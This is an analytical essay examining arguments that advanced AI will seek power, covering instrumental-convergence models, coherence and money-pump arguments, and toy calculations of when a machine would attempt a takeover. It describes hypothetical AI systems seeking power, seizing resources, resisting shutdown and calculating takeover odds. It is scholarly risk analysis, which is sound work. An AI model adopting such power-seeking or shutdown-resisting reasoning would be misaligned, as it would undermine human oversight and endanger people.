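Gallow gives a counterexample to the claim that an agent that wants later choices must also want to survive. An agent can take a safe option that ends the game with the agent alive, or play a round of Russian roulette with a 1-in-6 chance of death. If it survives the round, it gets the same choice again. Because playing can lead to more choices, an agent with random desires is more likely to play. The example assumes that the agent is as likely to value its death as its survival, which is an odd assumption about any machine built to do a job.

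None of the three biases points clearly towards killing everyone. The world might be more predictable without people in it, but a plan to remove them would depend on how they responded, which could leave a great deal to chance. A bias towards something also doesn't make it likely. People asked for a number between one and a billion are more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but hardly anyone will pick either. Gallow concludes that the biases support Bostrom's argument weakly at best, and that we need evidence about the desires future systems will have.

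One critic objected that none of the decisions in Gallow's draft included an action like improving technology or acquiring resources. The critic imagined a world described by a thousand numbers, which a machine can nudge up or down for a million steps. The machine could instead use its first step to improve its technology, which would make every later nudge more effective. If its desires are random, it is equally likely to prefer a particular plan that begins this way or a particular plan that doesn't. But nearly all the *best* plans might still begin with improving technology, which is what people usually mean by instrumental convergence. Gallow replied that there may be more plans that begin with such a step, but that they may also leave more to chance, and that he didn't know which effect would be larger.

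A smaller example shows what they disagree about. A machine can either move a pointer 1 centimetre a day for ten days, or spend the first day making a tool and then move the pointer 10 centimetres a day for nine days. The tool lets it move the pointer 90 centimetres instead of 10. A machine that wants the pointer as far left or as far right as possible will make the tool. But if the value of each history is independent of all the others, a machine that likes the pointer at 89 centimetres is no more likely than any other to like it at 90, and very few such machines would want the pointer as far over as it will go. Real goals usually have more pattern than this, so the case that machines will seek technology and resources is probably stronger than Gallow's results suggest.

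An earlier model by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares does include resources. They divide a universe into regions and let an agent move resources between them. Suppose the agent cares only about region A, and can spend three units of energy in region B to extract five. If the two extra units let it do better in A than it could under any plan without them, all its best plans exploit B. This remains true if the agent cares somewhat about B, provided it gains more in A than the most it could lose in B.

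This is much closer to Bostrom's argument, and it doesn't require random goals. Tarsney points out that it relies instead on substantial assumptions about the environment, including rules for how the resources used at one step produce resources at the next. The result also applies only if extraction yields at least as many resources as it uses, which it might not if overcoming resistance from the people living in the other region took a lot of resources.

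### Power as a wider range of lotteries

Tarsney wanted a result that depended less on a particular kind of goal or environment. He was answering both Gallow and an earlier working paper by Thorstad, *What power seeking theorems do not show*.

In Tarsney's model, a lottery is a set of final outcomes with a probability for each, such as a 70 per cent chance of tea and a 30 per cent chance of coffee. Each strategy open to an agent in a given position produces a lottery, and the agent has more power if it can choose from a larger set of lotteries. As before, nobody knows the agent's goal. Tarsney assumes that any assignment of utilities to outcomes is as likely as the same utilities shuffled among the outcomes, that he can't rule out any assignment in advance, and that the agent isn't indifferent to everything. He does not assume that the utilities are independent of each other.

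He then defines three strengths of convergence. Power is *weakly* convergent if an agent with a random goal is at least as likely to choose the more powerful of two positions as the less powerful one. It is *strictly* convergent if the agent is more likely to choose the more powerful position, and *absolutely* convergent if the agent chooses it with probability 1. Which of these is true depends on what makes one set of lotteries larger than another:

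| What the more powerful position offers | Strength of convergence |
|---|---|
| Every lottery the other position offers, and some more | Strict |
| A range that extends beyond the other's in every direction | Absolute |
| Every lottery in a relabelled copy of the other's set, and some more | Weak |
| A range that extends beyond a relabelled copy of the other's in every direction | Strict |

The first two results are fairly easy to see. If you gain an option without losing any, you can't be worse off and may be better off. If your range has grown in every direction, you can always shift a little probability from an outcome you like less to one you like more.

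A relabelled copy has the same shape but involves different outcomes. A shop that sells three drinks offers a relabelled copy of what a shop with two other drinks offers, and one more drink. Most people with random tastes would do better at the larger shop, but some extra options are of no use. Suppose one position gives you a 1/2 chance of tea, a 1/3 chance of coffee and a 1/6 chance of nothing. Another lets you choose between two lotteries:

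- a 1/3 chance of tea, a 1/2 chance of coffee and a 1/6 chance of nothing
- a 1/6 chance of tea, a 2/3 chance of coffee and a 1/6 chance of nothing

One position offers two lotteries and the other offers one, but the extra lottery appeals only to people who prefer coffee, and they would have chosen the two-lottery position without it. People who prefer tea choose the position with one lottery. A random agent is therefore equally likely to choose either position.

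Several of Bostrom's instrumental goals fit this scheme. An agent that is destroyed has only one lottery left, which is whatever happens without it. If it survives, it can usually get that same lottery by doing nothing, as well as others. Free information never reduces an agent's range, because the agent can ignore it. Money, energy and computing power may come close to extending an agent's range in every direction, although Tarsney admits that this takes a good deal of idealization.

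Gallow warns that results like these can be too easy to get. If power means the ability to pursue your ends without giving anything up, then it is worth having, but so is anything useful that you can have on those terms, even birthday candles. Tarsney accepts that his proofs are elementary but replies that they also bear on risk, because an agent that strictly prefers a more powerful position will accept some chance of disaster to reach it. For example, suppose an agent cares about only one outcome and can bring it about with probability 0.6. More power would raise this to 0.9, but trying to get the power carries a risk *p* of leaving the agent with no chance of the outcome. The agent will try if 0.9 × (1 − *p*) is more than 0.6, so it will accept any risk below 1 in 3.

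The more serious limitation is that real choices can seldom be ranked this neatly. Most actions make some things possible and rule out others, so when two positions are compared, usually neither offers everything the other does. Tarsney proves that no single scale of power could both rank every position and predict what an agent with an unknown goal would choose.

His proof compares two positions, illustrated here with ten possible outcomes. In the *veto* position, the agent can rule out any one outcome, and each of the other nine then has a probability of 1/9. In the *boost* position, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 3/12, and each of the others has a probability of 1/12.

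An agent that is easy to please might assign a utility of 1 to nine of the outcomes and 0 to the tenth. With a veto it can rule out the tenth, so its expected utility is 1. With a boost the tenth outcome still has a 1/12 chance, so its expected utility is 11/12. An agent that is hard to please might assign a utility of 1 to a single outcome and 0 to the rest. A veto gives it only a 1/9 chance of that outcome, while a boost gives it a 3/12 chance.

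| Agent | Expected utility with a veto | Expected utility with a boost |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please | 1 | 0.917 |
| Hard to please | 0.111 | 0.25 |

The two agents rank the same positions in opposite orders. We should expect machines to prefer the veto if most of them are easy to please, and the boost if most are hard to please. We can't predict which they will choose just from knowing that they all want power, because an agent that wants to prevent a few bad outcomes needs a different kind of power from one that wants to achieve a few good ones.

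### Near-absolute power

The disagreement between the two agents mostly disappears if one of them can gain nearly absolute power. Tarsney defines absolute power as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. An agent with absolute power can choose any lottery, so no other position can give it a higher expected utility, and nearly absolute power is almost as attractive.

To continue the example with invented numbers, suppose that both agents are in the boost position and can bid for near-absolute power. If the bid succeeds, the agent can bring about any outcome it chooses with probability 0.99, and the remaining 0.01 is spread evenly over the other nine outcomes. Success is worth 0.99 to the agent that is hard to please and about 0.999 to the one that is easy to please. If the bid fails, the agent gets an outcome it values at 0.

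The hard-to-please agent will make the bid if its chance of success is above about 25 per cent, because it has only 0.25 to lose. The easy-to-please agent has 0.917 to lose, so it needs a chance of about 92 per cent. At 2 per cent, neither will try. At 50 per cent, only the hard-to-please agent will, so you can't predict what an agent will do without knowing which kind it is. At 95 per cent, both will try, so you can predict the bid without knowing more about the agent's goals.

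An agent that already had what it wanted would be an exception. The easy-to-please agent gets an expected utility of 1 from the veto position, so it would not trade that position even for a guaranteed 0.999. Tarsney allows for this, since he expects near-absolute power to tempt most expected-utility maximizers unless their prospects without it are already very good or they would lose a great deal by seeking it.

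He contrasts this with a world of many powerful agents, much like today's human world. Even the most powerful people today can't hope for anything like absolute power, and seeking more power is risky and often means giving up other things, such as a quiet private life. If future AI systems operate in a world like that, instrumental convergence may be of relatively little use in predicting how they will behave.

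Bostrom's argument therefore relies on the first-mover thesis to explain much of why an AI would attempt a takeover, as well as how it could succeed. The models give the strongest reason to expect power-seeking when an agent is likely to succeed at it. If rivals will keep any one system from getting far ahead, we have less reason to expect a system with an unknown goal to attempt a takeover.

A machine with enough to gain might try to take power even at very poor odds. How many machines would do so depends on their goals. Tarsney doesn't claim that the goals of real AI systems will be anything like random, and he notes that a system might also have an aversion to seeking power. But he says that even a 50 per cent chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power would be more than enough to worry about.

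An agent can also gain power without taking it from anyone. Tarsney imagines a group of friends ordering a pizza. They all want mushrooms and green peppers, but if any of them suggested something else, the others would go along with it. Each friend therefore has absolute power over the pizza without reducing anyone else's. Power becomes at least partly rivalrous when agents want different things and won't give way, because one friend can then be sure of getting the pizza they want only if the others can't stop them.

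By definition, only one agent at a time can have a decisive strategic advantage. But the models define power as the range of outcomes an agent could bring about, and they don't include how gaining that power affects other people. Tarsney leaves open when an agent that seeks power for itself would also have reason to disempower others.

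## Must a superintelligence maximize expected utility?

Tarsney's proofs, like most of the earlier models, describe agents that maximize expected utility, so they might not apply to a superintelligence that chose in some other way. Many people who write about AI risk expect a superintelligence to be a maximizer. Starting from a theorem about preferences, they argue that any other agent will sometimes throw away things it wants, and that a very capable machine would not go on doing that. Tarsney says in a footnote that he is sceptical of this argument.

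### Four conditions on preferences

In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences fit the expected-utility formula if and only if they satisfy four conditions, or axioms. The preferences are between lotteries, and a certain outcome counts as a lottery with only one possible result. Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, gives the axioms in symbols. In plain words they are:

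- Completeness. Faced with any two lotteries, the agent either prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity. If the agent likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
- Independence. If the agent prefers X to Y, it also prefers a lottery that gives X with some probability and otherwise Z to one that gives Y with the same probability and otherwise Z.
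- Continuity. If the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then it prefers some gamble between X and Z to Y, and prefers Y to some other gamble between X and Z. So no outcome is so good or so bad that the slightest chance of it outweighs everything else.

Preferences are coherent if they satisfy all four, and coherent preferences can be turned into numbers. Suppose an agent prefers a car to a bicycle and a bicycle to nothing. We assign the car a utility of 1 and nothing a utility of 0, then offer the agent a choice between the bicycle for certain and a gamble that gives it the car with probability *p* and otherwise nothing. It will take the gamble if *p* is close to 1 and the bicycle if *p* is close to 0. If it is indifferent at *p* = 0.3, the bicycle has a utility of 0.3.

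Completeness means that the agent can compare the bicycle with a chance *p* of the car for every value of *p*. Continuity means that the agent prefers the bicycle when *p* is close enough to 0 and the gamble when *p* is close enough to 1. If the agent is indifferent between the bicycle and a 0.3 chance of the car, independence lets you replace the bicycle with that chance in any larger lottery. A lottery that gives the car with probability 0.2 and the bicycle with probability 0.5 is then as good as a 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.35 chance of the car. This is also the lottery's expected utility if the car has utility 1, the bicycle 0.3 and nothing 0.

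The agent need not do this arithmetic or represent any numbers internally. The theorem also doesn't show that violating the axioms leads to losing money or being cheated, so any reason for a machine to satisfy them has to come from somewhere else.

### Paying to go in a circle

Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay a dollar to swap any of these for one it prefers. It starts with A. A dealer offers it C for A and a dollar, then B for C and a dollar, then A for B and a dollar. The agent accepts each trade and ends up with A again, 3 dollars poorer. If it never learns, the dealer can repeat this until the agent's money runs out. Philosophers call such an agent a money pump.

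The agent can lose in this way even without a dealer. Yudkowsky (2017), in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, repeats Omohundro's example of someone who prefers Berkeley to San Francisco, San Jose to Berkeley, and San Francisco to San Jose. This person will waste a lot of time on taxi rides.

Yudkowsky calls a strategy dominated if some other strategy does strictly better. In one of his examples, Alice has 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades the 8 apples for 2 oranges, then trades one orange for 2 apples and another for 3. She ends with 5 apples and 1 orange, which is 3 apples fewer than if she had not traded. She lost apples because she gave 4 for each orange she got and accepted fewer for each one she gave up. If she had settled on one exchange rate and never given more apples for an orange or accepted fewer, she could not have lost fruit this way.

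He also gives a case where most people's preferences violate independence. Most people would rather have 1 million dollars for certain than a 90 per cent chance of 5 million. But most would also rather have a 45 per cent chance of 5 million than a 50 per cent chance of 1 million. The second choice is the same as the first, except that a coin is tossed beforehand and heads means you get nothing.

Now suppose a switch is set to the safe option, and if the coin lands tails, you get whichever option the switch is set to. Before the toss, you pay a penny to move the switch to the 5-million gamble, because you prefer a 45 per cent chance of 5 million to a 50 per cent chance of 1 million. When the coin lands tails, you prefer the certain million, so you pay another penny to move the switch back, which leaves you with the original setting and two pennies less.

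Omohundro and Yudkowsky conclude that capable machines will not have weaknesses like these. Omohundro argues that a machine that can examine and rewrite itself will repair them, because each one wastes something the machine could have used for its goals. The argument is that an agent that isn't an expected-utility maximizer is liable to follow dominated strategies, and sufficiently advanced machines won't follow them, so those machines will behave like expected-utility maximizers.

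Yudkowsky admits that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation. But he thinks people wouldn't be able to find the remaining inconsistencies in a much more powerful mind, so it would still look coherent to them. This is reasonable if the only inconsistencies left are too subtle for people to notice, but it doesn't apply to an obvious inconsistency that doesn't make the machine worse off.

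The simple money pump also works only on an agent that doesn't look ahead. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* warns that the argument has a serious flaw in this form, and then treats the trades as a sequence of choices. If the agent knows all three offers in advance, it can work out that once it has B, it will pay to swap it for A. Accepting the second offer would therefore mean giving up C and ending with A, and it prefers C to A. So it takes the first offer, refuses the second, and ends with C for a dollar. Its preferences are still circular, but it has bought something it preferred to what it had.

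For this reason, Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, counts a case as a money pump only if the agent ends up paying for something it could have kept for free, even though it knew in advance what choices it would face. He argues that there are money pumps of this kind for all four axioms.

### What counts as a loss

The taxi passenger wastes money only if all that matters to them is which city they are in. Somebody who enjoys taxi rides might be having a wonderful day. Shah, in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, turns this into a general objection. Let *h* be everything that has happened so far and *a* the machine's next action. Whatever the machine does, you can give it this utility function:

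U(h, a) = 1 if the machine's policy is to take action *a* after history *h*, and 0 otherwise

A machine that follows its policy gets a utility of 1 at every step, the maximum possible. So a machine that hums all day maximizes its utility, as does one that twitches at random or switches itself off whenever asked.

The formula needs a small change if the machine's actions affect how long it runs. Suppose its policy is to work for ten steps and then obey an order to shut down. By disobeying once, it would lose one point but might stay on for another hundred steps and score a point for each. If it instead scores 0 for every step after it first departs from its policy, obeying gives it the highest total.

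You can't use this utility function to predict the machine's behaviour, because you must already know that behaviour to write the function down. So if we know only that a superintelligence maximizes *some* utility function over whole histories, we know nothing about whether it will seek power. The pi machine sought the computing centre because its utility depended on how many digits it ended up with, not because it was coherent.

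The axioms rule out more behaviour if utility depends only on the final outcome. *A simple toy coherence theorem* (2024) considers a world in which each action fully determines the next state and only the final state has value. For example, a robot in such a world might be able to reach either of two rooms from either of two corridors, but always go to the left room from the north corridor and the right room from the south corridor. If it cares only about which room it ends in, it can't strictly prefer either one. But if its utility can depend on the whole journey, its behaviour is coherent. Even if only the final state matters, any behaviour is coherent for a robot that values all final states equally.

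Shah argues only that we can't infer from a system's intelligence that it has goals. People may still choose to build systems with goals, which he treats as a separate question. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts his argument as technically sound but says that it misses a connection. It proposes that behaviour is goal-directed if it can be predicted from a utility function that is shorter than a description of the machinery. "It tries to win" predicts a good deal of what a chess program will do and is much shorter than the program, while the utility function for a twitching robot is as long as the list of its twitches. This test is useful for telling the two apart, but it doesn't show that a superintelligence would be more like the chess program.

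In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Katja Grace (2021) argues against Shah that coherence arguments still give systems a push toward goal-directed behaviour, meaning that they consistently do whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely. In her view, a system that cares about several outcomes and keeps undoing its own work has a reason to make its preferences consistent, and will pursue those outcomes more effectively once it has. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* similarly holds that coherence does not logically require goal-directed behaviour, but that the two probably increase together.

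This kind of push is plausible for a system that already cares mostly about outcomes. To support Bostrom's conclusion, Grace would need to show that advanced systems will start out that way, and that they will fix their inconsistencies in ways that strengthen their goals. Someone whose preferences among onions, pineapple and mushrooms go in a circle can break the circle by changing any one of the three preferences, and the money pump argument doesn't determine which. Similarly, a machine that aims both to get more computers and to leave other people's computers alone could become coherent by giving up either aim.

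### The egg and the album

Thornley's objection concerns completeness. Suppose you are offered a Fabergé egg or your long-lost wedding album, and you don't prefer either. If you were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would be enough to make you choose it. But for most people who can't decide, a dollar won't settle it. Thornley calls this a preferential gap. You can still pick one, perhaps by tossing a coin, but that doesn't mean you have ranked them.

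An agent with even one preferential gap violates completeness, so it can't be an expected-utility maximizer. Let A be the egg, A+ the egg plus a dollar, and B the album. The agent prefers A+ to A but has a preferential gap between B and each of the others. It starts with A+. A dealer first offers to swap A+ for B. If the agent accepts, he offers to swap B for A. Neither swap goes against the agent's preferences, so it might accept both and lose a dollar without getting anything in return. Thornley traces this money pump to the philosopher Ruth Chang, and Gustafsson discusses it in his book.

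The agent might accept both offers, but it doesn't have to. Thornley suggests a policy of never choosing an option worse than one the agent has already turned down.

| What the agent does | What it ends with | Does the policy allow it? |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps A+ | Egg and a dollar | Yes |
| Swaps A+ for B, then keeps B | Album | Yes |
| Swaps A+ for B, then B for A | Egg | No, because it turned down A+ |

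The agent never has to act against its preferences to follow this policy. When it keeps B, for example, it isn't giving up anything it prefers to B. Thornley proves this for any agent that knows what offers are coming, can reason backwards from the last one, and has transitive strict preferences. Suppose the policy forbade Y, because Y is worse than some X that the agent had turned down, and so forced it to take Z although it preferred Y to Z. Since its strict preferences are transitive, Z would also be worse than X. The agent would then have foreseen that both remaining options were worse than X, and taken X.

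Gustafsson's argument for completeness therefore needs an extra assumption, that the agent's earlier choices don't matter to what it should do now. This assumption has some appeal, because the extra dollar is already gone when the dealer offers the egg for the album, and someone who had never been offered the dollar could rationally make the swap. Tarsney notes that an expected-utility maximizer does ignore its past choices. But an argument meant to show that machines will become maximizers can't simply assume that they already share this trait.

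Gustafsson also has a different aim. He wants to show that rationality requires an agent to satisfy the axioms, whereas Omohundro and Yudkowsky need to show that machines will satisfy them. Even if Gustafsson is right, a machine could follow Thornley's policy, lose nothing by it, and never have a reason to change.

If the argument for completeness fails, Gustafsson's arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity are weakened too, because they assume complete preferences. Thornley also finds that none of the usually cited theorems can replace these arguments. Several of them, like von Neumann and Morgenstern's, don't mention dominated strategies. The Dutch book arguments show that some agents will accept bets that guarantee a loss, but they constrain only an agent's beliefs. Yudkowsky thinks the real argument for expected utility is the complete class theorem, which does concern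 dominated strategies, but that theorem assumes complete and transitive preferences.

According to Thornley, Omohundro's own derivation has the same problem, because it treats preferences that don't form a cycle as if they were transitive. An agent could prefer X to Y and Y to Z but have no preference between X and Z. Its preferences would not be transitive, even though they don't form a cycle.

Thornley seems to be right that nobody has proved a machine must maximize expected utility to avoid sure losses. But his policy requires the machine to remember the options it has turned down, which could be a long list. He has also shown only that a capable agent could have preferential gaps, not that the machines people build will have them.

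Preferential gaps also don't make a machine safe. Suppose a machine values decimals of pi and decimals of *e*, and has no exchange rate between the two. It isn't an expected-utility maximizer, but if seizing a computing centre would let it calculate twice as many decimals of both, it has as good a reason to seize it as the pi machine had. The gap would matter only if seizing the centre meant more decimals of pi but fewer of *e*. Resources have so many uses that they will often help with everything a machine values.

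### Avoiding exploitation in other ways

The philosopher Adam Bales takes the objection further by arguing that an agent can avoid exploitation without maximizing expected utility. Thorstad cites him as doubting that "having and optimizing goals" is a good model of AI agents.

In Yudkowsky's switch example, the person who lost two pennies had complete preferences but violated independence. If they foresee that they would move the switch back after tails, they can leave it alone and lose nothing. Or they can pay the first penny, resolve not to touch the switch again, and keep that resolution when the coin lands tails. Either way, they avoid the sure loss and still violate independence.

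Both methods have drawbacks. If you leave the switch alone, you miss the gamble you preferred at the start. If you stick to your resolution, you have to turn down a certain million you would rather take, whereas Thornley's agent never has to act against a preference. A defender of the coherence argument could say that a superintelligence would rewrite itself to avoid such discomforts, but the argument would then depend on what a machine finds uncomfortable rather than on the claim that it is certain to lose money.

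A machine can also avoid exploitation if it never meets anyone who would exploit it. A money pump shows that an agent would lose in some possible situation. Whether a machine has a reason to change depends on how likely that situation is, how much it would lose, and how much effort the change would take. A defender of the coherence argument would have to show that advanced machines will meet enough of these situations to have a reason to remove every kind of incoherence. That would be hard to show for preferences between options a machine never has to choose between.

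### What training rewards

In another version of Yudkowsky's argument, as Tarsney describes it, optimization processes penalize sure losses and so weed out agents that suffer them, even if the agents notice nothing. Suppose developers train a delivery robot by trial and error and score it by how many parcels it delivers per hour. A robot that drives in circles gets a low score, and training will change it until it stops circling, even though it was maximizing a utility function that favoured circles.

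This answers Shah better than any theorem does, because it explains why a machine would care about outcomes. Developers care about outcomes, so they reward systems for achieving them. Harder tasks should make a machine care more about outcomes. A robot can deliver one parcel by following a fixed route, but to run a delivery business for a year it would have to notice when something had gone wrong and find another way to the same result. A system that reliably does this despite many different obstacles is steering towards an outcome, much as the pi machine does.

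But the claim is now about how people train machines, so it needs evidence about training. Its defenders would have to show that a system which learns to steer towards outcomes during training keeps doing so elsewhere, that it cares about outcomes beyond the task it was given, and that whatever else developers reward, such as following rules, doesn't restrain it. Training also removes only the inconsistencies that lower the score. If the robot never has to weigh parcels against wedding albums, training won't teach it to trade them off consistently. So training should produce systems that are fairly coherent about whatever they were trained to trade off, but perhaps not about much else.

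Developers could also reward coherence directly. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) proposes penalizing a model during training when it violates the axioms. The paper points out that if a model satisfies all the axioms, some well-defined objective fits its behaviour. It also warns that people may not want that objective. Researchers can measure how closely language models satisfy such axioms, but the content of the objective matters at least as much for Bostrom's argument.

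### How much of a maximizer Bostrom needs

Bostrom does not use the coherence argument in his 2012 paper, and one of his remarks counts against it. He says the risk of losing to a clever bookmaker gives an agent no "strong general instrumental reasons" to remove every inconsistency from its beliefs. The agent might even gain from some of them, for example by making a better impression on others.

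Although the remark is about beliefs and the coherence argument is mostly about preferences, the same reasoning applies, because an agent with circular preferences also has little to lose if it never meets a dealer. Bostrom also says in the same paper that an agent could be superintelligent without being fully rational about means and ends "in every domain". So it would be odd to defend him by insisting that a superintelligence must satisfy all four axioms.

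His book does assume a maximizer, but how much depends on this assumption varies from one of his conclusions to another.

An agent needs some skill at planning to see that surviving would help its goal, but it doesn't need complete preferences. People have vague and partly contradictory aims, yet they still take care to stay alive when they cross a road. In much the same way, an agent that pursues a goal competently can see the value of keeping that goal, improving its abilities and gathering resources that are useful and easy to get.

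At least for modest goals, Bostrom's claim about unlimited resources requires an agent that is more than competent. In a footnote, he considers an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use extra resources to check repeatedly that there are 32 and that they meet the specifications. If another check would raise its confidence that it has succeeded from 99.9 to 99.99 per cent, the check adds only 0.0009 to its expected utility. An expected-utility maximizer will still carry it out if nothing else it could do is better, whereas a merely competent agent might count the paperclips twice and stop. Bostrom says explicitly that his agent maximizes expected utility, and the example would not work otherwise.

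Whether a machine strictly maximizes expected utility also affects whether it takes gambles at long odds. In an earlier example, a machine attempted a takeover with only a 2 per cent chance of success, because success was worth 100,000 to it and cooperation only 10. A machine that ignores any outcome with a probability below 10 per cent would treat that takeover as a certain failure, so it would cooperate. This machine violates independence, because it prefers 100 to 10 but is indifferent between a 5 per cent chance of 100 and a 5 per cent chance of 10. But if its chance of success rises to 95 per cent, it ignores the risk of failure and will attempt a takeover worth only 100.

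Bostrom can argue that a machine with a decisive strategic advantage might use it even if the machine isn't a strict expected-utility maximizer. If a machine wants something badly enough and is almost certain to get it by taking control, most competent ways of making decisions will lead it to take control. But he needs a strict maximizer, or something close to one, to argue that a machine would gamble on a small chance of success or keep acquiring resources for ever smaller gains.

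Bostrom's premise is easier to believe if it assumes a competent agent instead of a maximizer, but his conclusion is then less secure. A maximizer whose utility function counts only decimals of pi will not hold back out of habit, loyalty or a sense that it has enough. A competent agent might hold back for any of these reasons, and they might not fit into a single utility function. Many people pursue their careers competently for decades without robbing anyone. To predict that a competent machine would behave differently, we need to know what else it cares about and how much it wants.

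### Services without an agent

Even the assumption of a competent agent may be too strong. Grace and Bostrom both write about a machine with its own preferences. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler suggested that advanced AI could instead consist of many services, each doing a limited task with limited resources and time. One might design circuits, another might test the designs, and others might develop new services. Together they could do anything a superintelligence could, and could speed up their own development, although no single system would pursue a goal for the world as a whole.

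A collection of services need not behave like one coherent agent, even if each service is coherent. Suppose three services vote on three plans. One ranks them A, B, C, another B, C, A, and the last C, A, B. Different majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, so the group has the same circular preferences as the agent that lost 3 dollars.

There are two reasons to expect economic pressure to favour agents. First, a company whose AI services kept reversing each other's decisions would probably put somebody in charge of them, possibly another AI system. Second, people are slow. If a human manager has to read every design and start every test, a competitor that lets an agent do so will finish sooner. Joseph Carlsmith's version of the argument for AI takeover, as Thorstad sets it out, includes strong incentives to build agents as a separate premise.

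The step from services to agents may also be short. Tarsney says that language models aren't particularly agentic by themselves, but he describes systems in which a user states an objective in ordinary language, a language model works out a plan, and software carries out the plan and adjusts it as results come in. Each part could count as a service in Drexler's sense, though the whole system behaves like an agent.

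Economic pressure is a good reason to doubt that the world will contain only bounded services, but a weaker reason to expect the kind of agent Bostrom describes. Customers will pay for a system that finishes a job without supervision, though few will want one that keeps acquiring resources afterwards. Somebody might still build such a system by mistake, and in Bostrom's argument one is enough if it is the first superintelligence. But if bounded services were already very good at research, strategy and computer security, everyone else could use them too, and the new agent would find it much harder to gain a decisive advantage.

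## Why the range and content of the goal matter

A machine can satisfy all four axioms, maximize expected utility perfectly and still have no use for power. If its only goal is to switch itself off within the next minute, ruling the world wouldn't help. Such a machine would have little practical value, but it shows that power-seeking depends on what a machine values, not only on whether it maximizes expected utility.

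Four features of a goal make the most difference. Suppose a machine looks after orchids. Its goal could be modest or ambitious in each of these ways:

| Feature of the goal | Modest version | Ambitious version |
|---|---|---|
| How far ahead it looks | Until Sunday | For ever |
| How much of the world it concerns | One greenhouse | Every place where orchids could grow |
| Whether anything would fully satisfy it | Forty living orchids are enough | More orchids are always better |
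| Whether it covers the machine's own conduct | Use only the water and power the owner supplies | Do anything that helps the orchids |

A goal can be ambitious in quantity but modest in duration, or the reverse. If a machine's goal is to have as many orchids as possible by Sunday, it can never have enough of them, but it has no use for a greenhouse that takes a year to build. If its goal is to keep forty particular orchids alive forever, it already has all the orchids it needs, but it has reason to guard against droughts, wars and what the owner's heirs might do.

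A long-range goal is a final goal about states of the world that are far in the future or large in scale. In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) illustrate why time matters with Stuart Russell's remark that "you can't fetch coffee if you're dead". Even a machine that only fetches coffee has a reason to survive, but only until it has delivered the coffee. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann worry mainly about machines whose goals would make survival and resources useful for much longer.

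### Waiting for a takeover to pay

Suppose that cooperating with people gives a machine 1 unit of utility in every period, for ever. If it tries to take over, it gets nothing for 20 periods, because it has to prepare and then overcome resistance, and after that it gets 10 units in every period. Like the agents in Turner and colleagues' model, the machine discounts later payoffs, here by a factor *d* for each period of delay. The two plans are then worth:

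Cooperate: 1 + d + d² + … = 1 / (1 − d)

Take over: 10d²⁰ + 10d²¹ + … = 10d²⁰ / (1 − d)

Takeover is better only if 10d²⁰ is greater than 1, which requires *d* to be above about 0.89. A machine with *d* = 0.85 will always cooperate, even if it is certain that a takeover would succeed, while a machine with the same skills and tastes but *d* = 0.95 will take over.

If the attempt might fail, and failure leaves the machine with nothing, the expected value of trying to take over is the value of success multiplied by its probability. At *d* = 0.95, a 30 per cent chance of success is barely enough to make the attempt worthwhile, since 0.3 × 10 × 0.358 is about 1.07.

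| Discount factor (*d*) | Value of a certain takeover, if cooperation is worth 1 | Chance of success the machine needs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.12 | Takeover is never worthwhile |
| 0.90 | 1.22 | 82% |
| 0.95 | 3.58 | 28% |
| 0.99 | 8.18 | 12% |
| 0.999 | 9.80 | 10% |

A machine whose goal ends after 20 periods never gains from a takeover, because all the benefits would arrive too late. It gets 20 units by cooperating and none by taking over. But if its goal lasts 23 periods and it doesn't discount future units, it gets 23 units by cooperating and 30 from a successful takeover.

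So a deadline protects people only if a takeover would take longer than the time the machine has. If the machine needed two periods instead of 20, any *d* above 0.32 would make a takeover worthwhile if it was certain to succeed. A large enough technological lead could shorten the wait in this way, and might give even a fairly impatient machine reason to take over. This gives the first-mover thesis another role in the argument.

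The example also assumes that the machine has a use for 10 units per period. If it would never want more than 1 unit per period, because its forty orchids are already thriving, then it gains nothing from a takeover at any discount factor, though it might still want to protect what it has.

### Goals that only sound modest

Bostrom describes an agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips and never stops checking them. The goal sounds modest, but he argues that the agent would keep acquiring resources for this checking, provided that further acquisition has "no relevant cost" to it.

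Suppose success is worth 1 to an agent that is 99 per cent confident it has succeeded. Another check would raise its confidence to 99.9 per cent, so the check is worth 0.009. If the check uses resources worth 0.01 to the agent, the agent skips it and stops. If the resources are worth only 0.001, the agent carries out the check but skips the next one, which is worth 0.0009. Because each check is worth a tenth of the one before, dividing the value of the resources used per check by a million leads to only six more checks.

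It is less clear why checking would lower the agent's expected utility. An agent that cares only about having 32 paperclips doesn't mind wasting time or electricity. Checking lowers its expected utility only if it puts the paperclips at risk, perhaps because handling them might bend one, or because buying more equipment might alarm somebody who could take the paperclips away. Designers could also make the goal subtract a little utility for every unit of energy the agent uses. But if this penalty covered only the agent's own energy use, the agent might persuade people to do the checking.

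Once the agent is 99 per cent confident that it has met its paperclip goal, taking control of the world can raise that probability by at most one percentage point. If a failed takeover would mean losing the paperclips, the agent will try only if its chance of success is above 99 per cent. Bostrom's example is therefore convincing for a singleton, which can acquire resources at almost no risk, but an agent that still has rivals would have very little reason to try to become a singleton.

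Bostrom's example of an agent that cares only about its home planet raises a similar issue. He expects the agent to keep expanding for ever smaller gains in safety and efficiency at home, because expansion takes almost no further resources after the first successful probe.

Suppose precautions on the planet already give the agent a 0.999 chance of keeping things as it wants them. Expanding into the rest of the galaxy can then raise that chance by at most 0.001. That is reason enough to expand if expansion has no downside, but not if there is a 1 in 500 (0.002) chance that a faulty probe will produce descendants that come back and attack the planet. The agent must also care about what happens on the planet more than eight years after it launches a probe, because the nearest star beyond the sun is more than four light-years away and nothing found there could be of use at home sooner.

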